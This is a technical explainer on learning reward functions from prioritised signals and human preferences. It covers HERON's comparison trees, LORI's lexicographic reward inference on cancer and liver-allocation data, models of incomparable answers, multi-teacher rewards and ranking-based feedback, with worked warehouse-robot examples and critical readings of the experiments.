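When adjacent signals in the order are strongly correlated, the second settles fewer pairs, because a pair that ties on the first is likely to tie on the second. For example, two segments with similar queues will usually have similar waiting times. If two normal signals have a correlation of 0.9, the second level settles about 11% of pairs, compared with 25% if they were uncorrelated.

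Bukharin and colleagues take the even shares as confirmation that one standard deviation is a good threshold. The shares do show that every signal has some influence, but whether that is desirable depends on what the operator meant by her ordering. If she meant that collisions always come first, she wants them to decide every pair that differs in collisions, even if that leaves few pairs for energy to decide.

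### Thresholds that are too wide

Early in training the warehouse robot drives badly. Some runs have no collisions and others have ten or more, and the standard deviation is 4. One run has no collisions and delivers 6 parcels. Another has 3 collisions and delivers 9. The difference in collisions is below the threshold, so it counts as a tie. The parcel threshold is still 1, so the second run wins on parcels. The reward model then learns from a label that is the opposite of what the operator asked for, and the procedure does not flag the error.

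The problem may go away as the robot improves, but only if the engineer collects new trajectories and recalculates the thresholds. Once one run in twenty has a single collision and the rest have none, the standard deviation is about 0.2, and a difference of one collision is again enough to decide a pair. Even then, an occasional run with thirty collisions can widen the threshold for all the others.

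The engineer can avoid the danger by setting the collision threshold to 0 and basing the thresholds for parcels and energy on standard deviations. HERON allows this, and Bukharin and colleagues mention that thresholds can reflect an expert's knowledge, though they did not use them that way in their experiments. A threshold of 0 is safe for collisions because most runs have none, so many pairs tie. If the top signal rarely ties exactly, as with the closest distance to a person, the engineer has to ask the operator what difference is too small to matter. The answer might be two centimetres, and it doesn't depend on how much the robot's runs vary.

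Bukharin and colleagues tried other thresholds and found that values from 0 to 2 standard deviations work well. This helps someone who wants a well-performing policy and doesn't know what threshold to pick. It is less helpful for an operator with a strict first priority, because the traffic and robotics tasks score a policy by a weighted sum, so a small loss on the top signal can be offset by improvements in the others. At 2 standard deviations, a difference of 8 collisions would count as a tie for the robot above.

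When the thresholds are 0 and signals rarely tie, the tree almost always compares trajectories by the first signal alone. If this works about as well as the full tree, the lower-priority signals may not have added much on that task.

Thresholds also filter out less luck than one might expect. Bukharin and colleagues say that thresholds ensure a signal settles a pair only if the two trajectories differ significantly on it. But if the signal is normally distributed, two runs of the same policy, which differ only by chance, will be more than one standard deviation apart 48% of the time. Reducing this to the 5% customary in statistics would require a threshold of about 2.8 standard deviations. Labels that come from luck alone favour either run equally often, so with enough pairs they mostly cancel out.

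### The traffic-light experiment

HERON's most detailed test uses a simulated road network with four crossings in a two-by-two grid. Each crossing has an agent that controls its lights and chooses an action every second. The roads between crossings are 400 metres long, and 700 cars an hour enter on each incoming lane. The agents train for three episodes of 3,000 time steps each.

The signals are the six from the traffic-light reward described earlier, including queue length, waiting time, delay and the number of vehicles that get through. Bukharin and colleagues measured a policy's performance by the weighted sum of these signals, using weights that earlier traffic researchers had tuned by hand.

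They compared HERON with three alternatives.

- The first was a policy trained directly on that hand-tuned reward.
- The second was a new weighted sum that used the same order of importance as HERON. After normalising the signals, they gave signal $i$ a weight of $\beta^i$ and tried ten values of $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1. At $\beta = 0.5$, for example, each signal has half the weight of the one above it.
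- The third was an ensemble, in which they trained a separate policy on each signal and combined the policies' choices at every step.

HERON scored significantly higher than all of them (t-test, p < 0.005). The ensembles did poorly in every environment where Bukharin and colleagues tried them. The researchers explain that a policy trained only on a minor signal learns nothing that helps with the task.

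HERON surprisingly did better than the policy trained on the hand-tuned reward, even though that reward was also the measure of success. HERON's reward must have been easier to learn from in the training time available, since it can't have captured the goal more accurately than the measure itself. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that a weighted sum can obscure a large change in one signal, while the tree detects it. They also suggested in 2023 that the learned reward is smoother than the raw signals. No separate experiment tests either explanation, and the policy trained on the measure itself might catch up with longer training.

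A different experiment by Bukharin and colleagues, closer to what an operator cares about, showed that changing the order of the signals changes the agents' behaviour. They kept the number of vehicles passed as the top signal and put queue length, waiting time or delay second. All three policies let a similar number of vehicles through. Only the policy that put waiting time second kept waiting times stable, and the policies that put queue length or delay second did better than it on those signals.

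The order also does harm when the expert gets it wrong. In further trials with other signals at the top, performance on the hand-tuned reward became unstable whenever waiting time was far down the list, because the policy could then keep a few cars waiting for a very long time without losing many comparisons. Bukharin and colleagues say that the designer can easily account for this, but she has to see it happen first and then train again with a new order.

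### A change of speed during training

HERON should still work well when the scale of a signal changes, because the signal's units don't affect the labels. Bukharin and colleagues give the example of rush hour. If traffic doubles, a weighted sum of the signals may grow sharply, which has much the same effect as suddenly increasing the learning rate (the size of the algorithm's corrections). The balance between the signals also shifts, as if someone had changed the weights.

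To test this, they changed the speed of the cars halfway through training, from 35 miles per hour to 25, 30, 40 or 45, and measured the finished policies at the new speed. Policies trained on a weighted sum were quite sensitive to the change. A learning rate a hundred times smaller made them steadier, but slowed learning and lowered the final reward. HERON's policies earned a high reward at all four speeds.

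The weighted sum needed normalised signals, and an engineer who normalises them before training has figures only for 35 miles per hour. The comparison leaves open the possibility that the weighted sum might recover part of the loss if she updated these figures as the traffic changed. HERON makes this adjustment automatically whenever it labels new trajectories.

### Robots whose true reward is a weighted sum

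In the robotics tasks, the signals have no clear order of importance. The simulator's own reward is a weighted sum of quantities such as progress towards the goal, the power used and whether the joints are at their limits. This makes the tasks a hard test for HERON, which is given an order of the signals but not the weighted sum used to evaluate its policies. Each column of the table shows policies trained on a different reward. The figures are their scores on the simulator's own reward, with the spread in brackets.

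| Robot | HERON | Weighted sum with falling weights | The simulator's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.0 (0.01) | 0.88 (0.02) | 0.99 (0.0) |
| Hopper | 0.78 (0.04) | 0.72 (0.05) | 0.86 (0.01) |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.62 (0.04) | 0.61 (0.04) | 0.94 (0.10) |
| Pendulum | 1.0 (0.0) | 0.99 (0.0) | 1.0 (0.01) |

HERON has a clear advantage over the weighted sum on Ant, a four-legged robot. On Hopper the advantage is about as large as the spread, and on Half-Cheetah and Pendulum it is 0.01, which is too small to mean anything. Bukharin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that HERON always does better.

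HERON does as well as training on the simulator's own reward on Ant and the simple pendulum, somewhat worse on Hopper, and only two thirds as well on Half-Cheetah. The 2023 version reported a match on two of the three robots. Half-Cheetah has two signals, the robot's progress and its power use. Doing well depends on how much extra power a little more speed is worth, which the order of the signals does not specify. The weighted sum with falling weights falls short by almost the same amount, so roughly guessing the weights worked no better than using the order alone.

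### Training time and tuning

HERON trains a reward model as well as a policy, so each training run takes an average of 25% longer than with a weighted sum. Collecting trajectories adds no extra work, since most reinforcement learning algorithms do it anyway.

This has to be weighed against the number of runs an engineer needs to find a good reward. Bukharin and colleagues compared four ways of searching for one in the traffic task. They gave HERON either the exact order of the signals or only the three most important signals without their order, which leaves six possible orders. The weighted sum either used the known order with a single parameter $\beta$ or had all its weights free. They searched for the free weights with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier sets of weights to choose the next one.

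Both versions of HERON did significantly better than the weighted sum. Bayesian optimisation found good policies, but it needed 5 to 15 times as many rounds of tuning as HERON. Each HERON round takes about 25% longer, so Bayesian optimisation used roughly 4 to 12 times as much computing time.

These figures depend on scoring every round of tuning with the hand-tuned reward to guide the search, but real projects rarely have such a reward. If the warehouse operator had one, she could train the robot on it directly. Without one, a person has to watch the robot after every round and judge whether it has improved. Reducing the number of rounds then matters even more, because each takes up that person's time. But nobody has measured how many rounds an operator and an engineer would need in that situation with either method.

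### Whether people would agree with the tree

Bukharin and colleagues argue that a comparison tree resembles how people decide, because people look at the most important factor first and turn to the next if the first doesn't settle the choice. Their experiments don't test this claim, since all the labels come from the tree and no one asked people to judge the same pairs.

Bukharin and colleagues compared HERON with simulated human feedback on the pendulum task, where the agent has to swing a pole upright and keep it there. To simulate the feedback, a program selected whichever trajectory earned more of the true reward. They varied the number of these answers and kept the number of HERON's comparisons fixed. They found that HERON could do as well as the simulated feedback, but warn that other environments may not give the same result.

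The pendulum is also an unusually easy case for the tree. It has only three signals, which are the angle, the speed of rotation and the force applied. The true reward is a weighted sum of them, and Bukharin and colleagues ordered them for HERON by the size of their weights, so the order came from the very reward the method was meant to learn. An operator who orders real signals from experience may put one in the wrong place, as the trials with waiting time show, and the signals may leave out something she would notice if she watched the run.

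Bukharin and colleagues accept that HERON cannot work in that second case, where the signals are insufficient to model the true reward, and say that human comparisons would probably be the best choice there, at a much higher cost. They also propose, but have not tried, a combination in which human judgement is the first level of the tree and measured signals settle the pairs that people call equal. For the warehouse robot, a person would mark down the run that blocks an aisle for ten minutes, and the program would still separate two faultless runs by their parcels and energy. However, every pair would need a human answer first, so most of HERON's savings would disappear.

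### Signals of nearly equal importance

An operator may be certain that avoiding collisions matters most but unsure whether parcels matter more than energy. Bukharin and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that not every problem has an obvious ranking. They suggest randomly swapping the order of signals whose ranking is unclear, with a fixed probability, each time the program compares a pair, but they leave this for future work.

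Suppose the robot's thresholds are 0, 1 and 5, and a coin toss decides whether parcels or energy is compared first. Run C still loses to all the others, because collisions are compared before either. D still beats A, because they tie on parcels and energy decides in either order. The outcome is random only for pairs in which parcels and energy conflict. B delivers three more parcels than A but uses 30 more units of energy, so each wins half the time, and the same is true of B and D. Over many similar pairs, the reward model learns to give such runs roughly equal scores.

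If parcels matter slightly more, the program can put them first 70% of the time. B then beats A in 70% of the comparisons, which corresponds to a gap of $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$ between their scores in the Bradley–Terry model. But B would also win 70% of the time if it had delivered thirty more parcels than A instead of three. An operator who regards the two signals as comparable is probably thinking of how many units of energy a parcel is worth, but the swapping probability only controls how often each signal comes first.

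*On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements* (2025) describes hierarchical models in which several variables can share a level. These models compare the combination of the variables' values at each level and move to the next level only if the combinations are equal. A variable can also appear on more than one level. In an example about saving lives, the first level contains adults and children together and the second contains children alone, so the total number of people matters most and the number of children breaks ties.

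For the robot, the first level would contain only collisions, and the second would combine parcels and energy. If ten units of energy are worth one parcel, D scores 3 on the second level and A and B score 2 each. D therefore comes first, A and B tie, and C is last because of its collision. The engineer has to ask the operator for one exchange rate between parcels and energy, but she still doesn't need one for collisions.

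## Inferring the priorities from observed choices

HERON needs an expert who can state the order of the signals, but sometimes only records of choices are available. For example, a warehouse may have years of notes on which robot runs a dispatcher preferred, but the dispatcher has left or could never explain the rule. A program then has to work out from the choices which criteria mattered and in what order.

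### Learning the order of known attributes

Priorities are easiest to infer when the attributes are known and the choices contain no errors. An attribute can come first if no recorded choice favours the run that did worse on it. Suppose the dispatcher preferred run A to C, B to D, and D to A. Parcels can't come first, because C delivered more than A. Energy can't either, because B used more than D. Collisions can, because A had fewer than C and the other two pairs tie. The program then sets aside the choice between A and C, which collisions explain, and repeats the test on the other two. B delivered more parcels than D but used more energy, so the three choices put collisions first, parcels second and energy third.

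A single mistake can make this procedure fail. If the records also contain a choice of C over B, every attribute has at least one choice against it, so none can come first. The program must then search for the order that contradicts the fewest choices. The number of possible orders grows quickly, from 6 for three attributes to 3,628,800 for ten.

The order of priorities may also depend on the value of another attribute. *Constrained Optimization with Qualitative Preferences* (2021) gives the example of a diner who cares more about the soup than the drink if the main course is meat, and more about the drink than the soup if it is fish. A lexicographic preference tree can represent this. Each node holds an attribute and a ranking of its values, and each value has its own branch. To compare two meals, the program starts at the top node. If the meals differ on that attribute, the program prefers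 the one with the higher-ranked value. If they have the same value, it follows that value's branch to the next attribute, which may differ between branches. HERON's comparison tree, in contrast, checks the same signal next whatever value the two runs share.

*Human-In-The-Loop Learning of Qualitative Preference Models* (2019) describes a car buyer who looks first at body type and likes minivans best. Among minivans, the buyer looks next at price, preferring medium to low and low to high. The paper's definition allows a branch to omit attributes, so two different cars can tie. *The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences* (2022) requires every attribute to appear exactly once on every branch, which rules out such ties.

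The trees need attributes with only a few distinct values, so an engineer would have to sort energy use into bands such as low, medium and high. They also grow quickly as attributes are added. A complete tree over ten yes-or-no attributes has 1,023 nodes, most of which will have few recorded choices to learn from. Like the simpler methods, the trees need the list of attributes in advance.

### How LORI works

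Hüyük and colleagues presented LORI, short for Lexicographically-Ordered Reward Inference, at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2022. It learns the criteria themselves, as reward functions $r_1, \dots, r_k$, along with their order. For each level $i$, the model gives a probability that run $x$ is significantly better than run $y$, and one that it is significantly worse:

$$P(x \succ_i y) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\alpha_i[r_i(x)-r_i(y)-\varepsilon_i]\big)}, \qquad P(x \prec_i y) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\alpha_i[r_i(y)-r_i(x)-\varepsilon_i]\big)}.$$

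The remaining probability, $P(x \equiv_i y) = 1 - P(x \succ_i y) - P(x \prec_i y)$, is the chance that the difference does not matter. The threshold $\varepsilon_i$ is the difference at which "better" becomes more likely than not, and $\alpha_i$ measures how consistent the choices are at that level.

A level counts only if all the levels above it tie, so the probability that the person chooses $x$ is

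$$P(x \succ y) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} P(x \succ_i y) \prod_{j<i} P(x \equiv_j y).$$

With one level and a threshold of 0, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

For the robot, let level 1 be collisions with $\alpha_1 = 10$ and $\varepsilon_1 = 0.5$, and let level 2 be parcels with $\alpha_2 = 2$ and $\varepsilon_2 = 1$. Run A has one collision fewer than C, so level 1 favours A with a probability of 99.3%, and C's six extra parcels matter only in the remaining 0.7% of cases. Runs B and D have no collisions, so level 1 ties with a probability of 98.7%. Level 2 then favours B, which delivered three more parcels, with a probability of 98.2%. Over both levels, B is chosen with a probability of 97.6% and D with a probability of 0.7%. In the remaining 1.7% of cases, the runs tie at both levels.

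To fit the model, the program uses gradient descent, adjusting the reward functions and thresholds in small steps to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Hüyük and colleagues set every $\alpha_i$ to 1, because scaling the rewards and thresholds has the same effect as changing them. The program infers which criterion belongs at which level from the choices alone. If putting collisions first best explains the choices, the first reward function comes to depend mainly on collisions.

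The engineer still chooses the form of the reward functions. In both studies below, each reward function is a weighted sum of two known quantities, with an upper limit added in the first study. LORI therefore had to find the weights, the thresholds and the order, but not which quantities to measure.

### How many levels to fit

The engineer also has to choose the number of levels, $k$. A few are usually enough, because the lower criteria seldom decide a choice.

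Hüyük and colleagues tested this on artificial choices that depended on ten ordered criteria. They fitted models with one to ten levels to 10,000 pairs and measured the error of the predicted probabilities on another 10,000. The error fell sharply up to the third level and more slowly up to the seventh. Levels eight to ten brought no improvement because their effects were smaller than the noise in the choices. Computation time also grows with the square of the number of levels, $k$.

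In another simulation, the priority order of two treatment goals switched at a patient age of 40. The researchers gave LORI the general form of the switch and had it estimate the switching age and the sharpness of the change from 1,000 comparisons. This method can handle the kind of case lexicographic preference trees were designed for, but only if the engineer already suspects that age matters.

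### The simulated cancer treatment

Hüyük and colleagues first tested LORI on simulated cancer patients. At each of 20 steps, a patient is either treated or not. Treatment shrinks the tumour but also lowers the white blood cell count, which starts at 8 and would fall towards about 2.2 under constant treatment. The simulated clinicians are set up to prioritise an average count of at least 5, and then the smallest possible tumour. Their first criterion is therefore the average count, capped at 5, and their second is minus the average tumour volume.

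The clinicians followed the best policy half the time and acted at random otherwise. The researchers generated 1,000 treatment histories this way and sampled 1,000 pairs of them. They labelled each pair with a probabilistic rule based on the two criteria and fitted three methods.

- LORI learned two ordered reward functions from the labels.
- T-REX, a method from 2019, learned a single reward function from the same labels.
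- Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning inferred a single reward function from the treatment histories, without the labels.

They then tested the predictions on 1,000 new pairs and trained a policy on each learned reward. The table shows averages over five repetitions, with error bars in brackets. The last column shows how often a history from the trained policy ranks above one from the clinicians under the true preferences.

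| Method | Choices predicted correctly | Policy preferred to the clinicians' |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning | 88.1% (0.95) | 65.6% (1.1) |
| T-REX | 89.1% (0.61) | 65.7% (1.2) |
| LORI | 92.4% (2.71) | 71.5% (3.8) |
| Best policy for the true criteria | | 75.1% (1.3) |

LORI has the best averages, but its results also vary the most between repetitions. LORI's policy beat T-REX's in 68.9% of direct comparisons, with an error bar of 15 points, and the best policy beat LORI's in 62.0%, with an error bar of 16 points. With only five repetitions, these two figures are weak evidence of how large the differences are.

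The design also favours LORI in two ways. The researchers drew the labels from LORI's own formula with two levels, so LORI's form matched the data exactly and T-REX's could not. LORI's reward functions could also level off at a learned limit, like the clinicians' cap of 5, whereas T-REX used a weighted sum without a limit. Part of the gap in accuracy may therefore come from T-REX's lack of a cap rather than its lack of a priority order. Testing a single reward with a cap would have separated the two explanations.

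A control experiment removed the first advantage by drawing the labels from a single weighted sum. T-REX then predicted 97.0% of the choices correctly and LORI 96.9%, so LORI's second level made little difference to accuracy when it wasn't needed. LORI's policy beat the clinicians' policy 79.0% of the time, compared with 72.8% for T-REX's policy and 74.4% for the policy that was supposed to be best. LORI's could score higher than that policy because training maximises the average reward, while the score counts how often one history beats another.

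### Who receives a liver

The liver study used real decisions. Its main finding was that extra benefit makes up for a difference in need only up to about two months. The details of the fit help show how strict this priority is.

Whenever a patient received a liver, Hüyük and colleagues counted that match as preferred to every other match possible at the time. This gave 2,450,718 preferences from 3,942 livers, or about 620 per liver. All the preferences from one liver have the same preferred match, so the evidence is closer to a few thousand independent choices than to millions.

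The fitted reward functions, with benefit and need in days, are

$$r_1 = 0.0001 \cdot \text{benefit} + 0.0139 \cdot \text{need}, \qquad r_2 = 0.0562 \cdot \text{benefit} + 0.0002 \cdot \text{need},$$

with thresholds of 0.8944 and 1.8830. The first level is almost entirely need and the second almost entirely benefit. Dividing the first threshold by the weight on need gives 64 days, which is where the limit of about 65 days comes from.

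The limit is approximate, because benefit still has a small weight in $r_1$. At a difference of 75 days, the other patient would have to gain roughly 1,500 more days of life to be the more likely choice, though because the weight is rounded, the figure could be anywhere between 1,000 and 3,000. The fit could not have shown a perfectly strict priority, because the program adjusts the logarithms of the weights, so no weight can reach zero.

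The limit also concerns which patient is more likely to receive the liver. If one patient's need is greater by 130 days but benefit strongly favours the other, the formula still gives the liver to the patient with less need about 29% of the time. A rule that truly put need first would almost never do this.

The reported value of the second threshold, 1.8830, is puzzling. According to the published formula, raising the last threshold lowers the probability of every recorded choice, so the best fit should set it to 0. The reported value suggests that the program handled complete ties differently, perhaps by splitting them evenly between the two options.

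The researchers compared LORI only with a linear weighted sum. A single reward in which need counts for much more when a patient has only weeks to live might explain the same decisions. Need and benefit also overlap, because both rise by one day if a patient's expected survival without a transplant falls by one day. The researchers compared the trade-offs the two models imply, but not how well each predicts decisions left out of the fit.

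### When people cannot choose

LORI assumes that the person always makes a choice. The 2017 loop let people say they couldn't compare two clips, but the software discarded those answers. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) treat such answers as information in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*. Their model allows four answers: the first run is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable. They assume that people answer "incomparable" because each run is better on some objective, not because the question was unclear.

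Psychological studies that Drago and colleagues cite partly support this assumption. In a 1992 study, people put off a decision more often when the options conflicted more. In a 2022 study, people who could defer chose more consistently than people who had to choose. But a 1997 study found that people also defer when the options are about equally attractive, so an answer of "incomparable" may sometimes mean "equal".

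The model gives each run a list of $d$ utilities, one per objective. Let $\delta_i$ be the difference between the two runs on objective $i$, and $\bar\delta$ the average of these differences. Each answer has a score:

- first run better: $\tfrac12\sum_i \delta_i$
- second run better: $-\tfrac12\sum_i \delta_i$
- equal: $a$
- incomparable: $b + c\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\delta_i - \bar\delta)^2}$

The probability of an answer is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four scores. $a$ and $b$ describe how readily the person gives the last two answers, and $c$ describes how strongly she reacts to conflict. With $a = 1$, $b = 0$ and $c = 0.5$, the probabilities for three pairs of runs are as follows.

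| Differences on two objectives | First better | Second better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 84% | under 1% | 11% | 4% |
| 3 and −3 | 8% | 8% | 21% | 64% |
| 0 and 0 | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |

The extra answer makes the model harder to fit. If the operator calls two runs incomparable, differences of 3 and −3 fit her answer well, and so do −3 and 3, but their midpoint, 0 and 0, fits it badly. There are therefore two separate regions of low loss, and a program that improves its estimate in small steps can get stuck in the wrong one. Drago and colleagues prove that every model that behaves sensibly in such cases has this problem when there are two or more objectives. They give a procedure that finds the best fit for two objectives, but finding it for three remains an open problem.

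They also work out what unlimited answers can reveal, assuming that the number of objectives is known and that each utility is a weighted sum of known features. The comparisons must also be varied enough, which with 25 features, for example, requires at least 325 distinct differences between runs. The answers then always determine the sum of the objectives. With two objectives, they also determine each one, apart from which is which and how strongly the two conflict. With three or more, infinitely many different sets of objectives fit the answers equally well.

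The only experiment is a simulation on a grid of 25 squares. Its 5,000 comparisons were drawn from the model itself, so it favours the method, as LORI's cancer study does. With two objectives, the program recovered the reward for reaching a target square almost exactly. With three, it attributed part of the penalty for standing next to an obstacle to the other two objectives, as the theory predicts. Drago and colleagues did not test the method with experts who don't follow the model, leaving that to future work.

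The model can't represent an order of importance, because it adds the objectives up and treats a conflict the same way whichever objective is ahead. Its fourth answer, "incomparable", can still help show whether priorities are strict. An operator who puts collisions first without exception can always choose between a run with a collision and one without. If she has seen both runs clearly and still often calls such pairs incomparable, she doesn't put collisions strictly first.

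### A separate reward for each teacher

Collecting the answers about each objective separately removes the ambiguity about which objective is which. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) take this approach with several teachers who want different things. In one task, teacher A wants a simulated running robot to go fast and teacher B wants it to save energy.

1. The agent first explores without any reward, so that the teachers have varied behaviour to compare.
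2. Each teacher compares pairs of segments, and the program fits a separate reward model to that teacher's answers.
3. The program trains a population of six policies, each on a different weighted sum of the learned rewards. It recalculates all stored rewards whenever the reward models change, and then returns to step 2.

The result is a set of policies that make different compromises, from which people pick one afterwards. LEMUR does not infer how much weight each teacher should get or whether one takes priority. If a safety officer compared the warehouse robot's runs for collisions and a dispatcher compared them for parcels, the two learned rewards could become two levels of a lexicographic order, but someone would still have to specify which comes first.

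In the main version of LEMUR, every question specifies how much each component of the reward should count, with weights close to the teacher's own. Without these weights, the answers would reveal only one combination of the components. A program can answer such questions easily, but Drago and colleagues criticise a similar earlier method because people would first have to put numbers on their preferences. Adikari and colleagues report that LEMUR still finds effective compromises without the weights.

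The LEMUR experiments used a lunar lander, two running robots and a robot arm that closes a drawer, with programs as teachers. A method that pooled all answers into one reward model made no progress, and neither did one that trained a policy on the average of the learned rewards. This is partly because the scoring counts, for each teacher, only the policy in a method's set that serves that teacher best. LEMUR can therefore satisfy two teachers with two different policies, while the other two methods each produce only one.

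The comparison with PbMORL, a 2025 method that also trained six policies, is fairer. One measure, hypervolume, is larger when a set of policies achieves better and more varied compromises. On the hopping robot, LEMUR's hypervolume was 3.67 million and PbMORL's was 2.27 million. On the other three tasks, the difference was within one standard deviation, and PbMORL had the higher average on two.

LEMUR normally used 3,900 answers per teacher on the second running robot, though 260 were enough for adequate policies. It still performed reasonably with 15% of the answers reversed. In a small test with people, two of the researchers acted as teachers and gave 200 answers each in under half an hour. The resulting policy visibly balanced long, fast strides with a low, calm gait. This shows that the procedure can work with human answers, but the two teachers knew the method and followed written instructions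 about what to prefer.

### Telling a strict priority from a steep trade-off

An operator who has never chosen a run with a collision may always put avoiding collisions first, or she may think a collision is as bad as losing 50 parcels and never have seen a pair of runs that differed by that many. The most informative data are pairs in which one run has one more collision but delivers more parcels, with a larger difference in parcels in each successive pair. The table shows how often she would choose the run without the extra collision under each rule. The first column of percentages is for the 50-parcel trade-off and uses the Bradley–Terry formula with 0.1 points per parcel. The second is for the strict priority and assumes that she makes a mistake in 2% of her answers.

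| Extra parcels in the run with the collision | A collision costs 50 parcels | Strict priority |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 98% |
| 20 | 95% | 98% |
| 40 | 73% | 98% |
| 50 | 50% | 98% |
| 60 | 27% | 98% |
| 100 | 1% | 98% |

At 10 parcels the two rules predict the same answers, so no amount of such data can distinguish them. At 20 it would take a couple of hundred answers to do so, and at 100 a handful is enough. If the robot can't deliver more than 20 parcels in a run, the records won't contain pairs that distinguish the rules in a few answers, and someone has to ask the operator to compare invented runs.

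Even then, her answers only give a lower limit on her exchange rate, if she has one. If the riskier run delivers 500 more parcels in each of 60 pairs and she chooses the safer run every time, we can be fairly certain that she would choose the riskier run in less than 5% of such pairs. Her exchange rate would then be above 500 parcels per collision, but it could still be 5,000.

When the top criterion is measured on a continuous scale, such as the distance the robot keeps from people, the engineer should also vary how much the runs differ on it. Under a weighted sum, doubling the difference in distance doubles the number of parcels needed to offset it. Under a lexicographic order with a threshold, the choice depends only on parcels while the difference in distance is below the threshold, and no number of parcels can offset a difference above it. Only the lexicographic rule can produce cyclic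 preferences, so triples of runs with small differences in distance are worth including.

Repeating some pairs helps to identify slips. Someone who chooses the run with the collision by mistake does so about equally often whether it delivers 10 extra parcels or 100, while someone who is trading collisions against deliveries chooses it more often as the number of extra parcels rises. The form should offer "equal" and "cannot compare" as separate answers, because "equal" suggests a tie and "cannot compare" suggests an unresolved conflict.

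Records of past decisions rarely contain such a range. To show whether need has strict priority, the liver data would have to include many decisions in which one patient was a few months closer to death and the other stood to gain several more years of life.

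## Collecting rankings and getting more from each answer

When past choices don't show clearly what the operator wants, someone has to ask her, and her time is limited. An answer to "A or B?" gives one ordered pair of runs. Feedback efficiency is the number of ordered pairs per answer, so it is 1 when each question compares two runs. An engineer can raise it by asking her to rank several runs, or can choose questions whose answers are more informative for training the reward model. HERON uses a comparison tree to label pairs without asking anyone, but it only works when measured signals capture the goal.

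### Asking for a ranking

The direct way to collect a ranking is to show the operator several clips and ask her to put them in order. It helps if she picks the best clip first, then the best of those left, and so on. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, suggest that people may struggle to give a full ranking when the differences are subtle, and that this partly explains why researchers usually ask about pairs. Rankings of three to five clips are therefore a sensible start.

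The Plackett–Luce model describes this step-by-step choice. If a person ranks $K$ runs in the order $\tau_1, \tau_2, \dots, \tau_K$, the probability of her ranking is

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2 \succ \dots \succ \tau_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{\exp R(\tau_k)}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} \exp R(\tau_j)}.$$

Each factor is the probability that she picks run $\tau_k$ as the best of the remaining runs. With two runs, the only factor is the Bradley–Terry formula.

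Suppose the reward model scores run B at 2, run D at 1 and run A at 0. The probability that the operator picks B first is $e^2/(e^2+e+1) = 0.67$. The probability that she then picks D over A is $e/(e+1) = 0.73$. The full order B, D, A therefore has a probability of 0.49, compared with 0.02 for the reverse order. As before, the program adjusts the reward model to make the observed rankings as probable as possible.

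A ranking of three runs contains three ordered pairs, but it gives less information than three separate comparisons because two of the pairs can imply the third. If the runs have equal scores and the person's rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, we can calculate how many separate comparisons of randomly chosen pairs would let us estimate the scores as precisely as one ranking does.

| Runs in the ranking | Ordered pairs | Equivalent number of separate answers |
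|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.4 |

The operator has to watch five clips to rank them, but ten to twelve to compare five or six separate pairs. Ranking saves her time if she can keep the five clips in mind without replaying them.

The Plackett–Luce formula does not allow ties. If the operator can call two clips equal, an engineer can split the ranking into pairs and give each of the two possible orders of a tied pair half the weight, as in the 2017 loop.

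### Fitting the whole ranking or its pairs

A ranking without ties can also be split into pairs. The program then trains on the pairs with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, as if each pair were a separate answer. In 2023, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao mathematically compared splitting with fitting the whole ranking. According to Katkuri and colleagues' summary, fitting the whole ranking is asymptotically more efficient, meaning that with enough rankings, the estimated reward varies less around the true one.

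The advantage is small for short rankings. When scores are equal, as in the case above, splitting increases the variance of the estimated scores by about 4% for rankings of three items and 9% for rankings of five. The increase stays below one third for rankings of any length.

In practice, splitting rankings into pairs often works better than learning from whole rankings. Lee, Yi and Oh proved that longer rankings can make learning more efficient under the Plackett–Luce model, but found that splitting them took less computation and gave better results. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) also reports better results from pairs in most cases. The theoretical advantage depends on people ranking as the Plackett–Luce model assumes, which may explain why the results differ from the theory.

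### Building a ranked list from questions about pairs

The operator can rank clips by comparing only two at a time. One method, binary insertion, adds clips to a list one by one.

1. The program shows her the new clip next to the one in the middle of the list.
2. If the new clip is better, the program continues in the upper half of the list. If it is worse, the program continues in the lower half. If the two are equal, the new clip joins the other one's group.
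3. The program repeats this until it has found the new clip's place.

Suppose the list is B, D, A, C, and the new clip shows run E, which had no collisions and delivered 7 parcels. The program first asks the operator to compare E with D. By her strict priorities, she prefers E because it delivered one more parcel. The program then asks her to compare E with B, and she prefers B, so E goes between B and D. Her two answers give four new ordered pairs, including E over A and E over C, which she never had to judge.

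For a list of 16 clips without ties, placing the second clip takes one answer, the third and fourth take at most two each, the next four at most three each, and the last eight at most four each. The total is at most 49 answers for 120 ordered pairs, or at least 2.4 pairs per answer. No other method of asking about pairs can guarantee the full order with fewer than 45 answers, because 16 clips have more than $2^{44}$ possible orders and each answer at best halves the number that remain.

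Asking 49 separate questions gives only 49 ordered pairs, but the operator can see up to 98 different clips instead of 16. Choi and colleagues call the number of clips per answer sample diversity, which is 2 for separate questions and 0.33 for the list of 16. As a list grows, each answer yields more pairs but fewer new clips. A reward model trained on a few long lists ranks the clips in them very well, but those clips may not include any narrow aisles or blocked doors.

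SeqRank, which Hwang and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a compromise. As Choi and colleagues describe it, SeqRank compares each new clip with one already collected. If clip B beats D and D then beats A, it infers that B beats A. If A beats D instead, the order of A and B remains unknown. Each answer adds about one new clip and, in theory, yields 1.39 ranked pairs.

### What longer lists gained in LiRE

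Choi and colleagues based their method, LiRE, on binary insertion. It is for offline learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of trajectories and cannot try anything new. They started a new list after every 100 answers, so 500 answers produced five lists. They then trained the reward model on all the pairs in each list.

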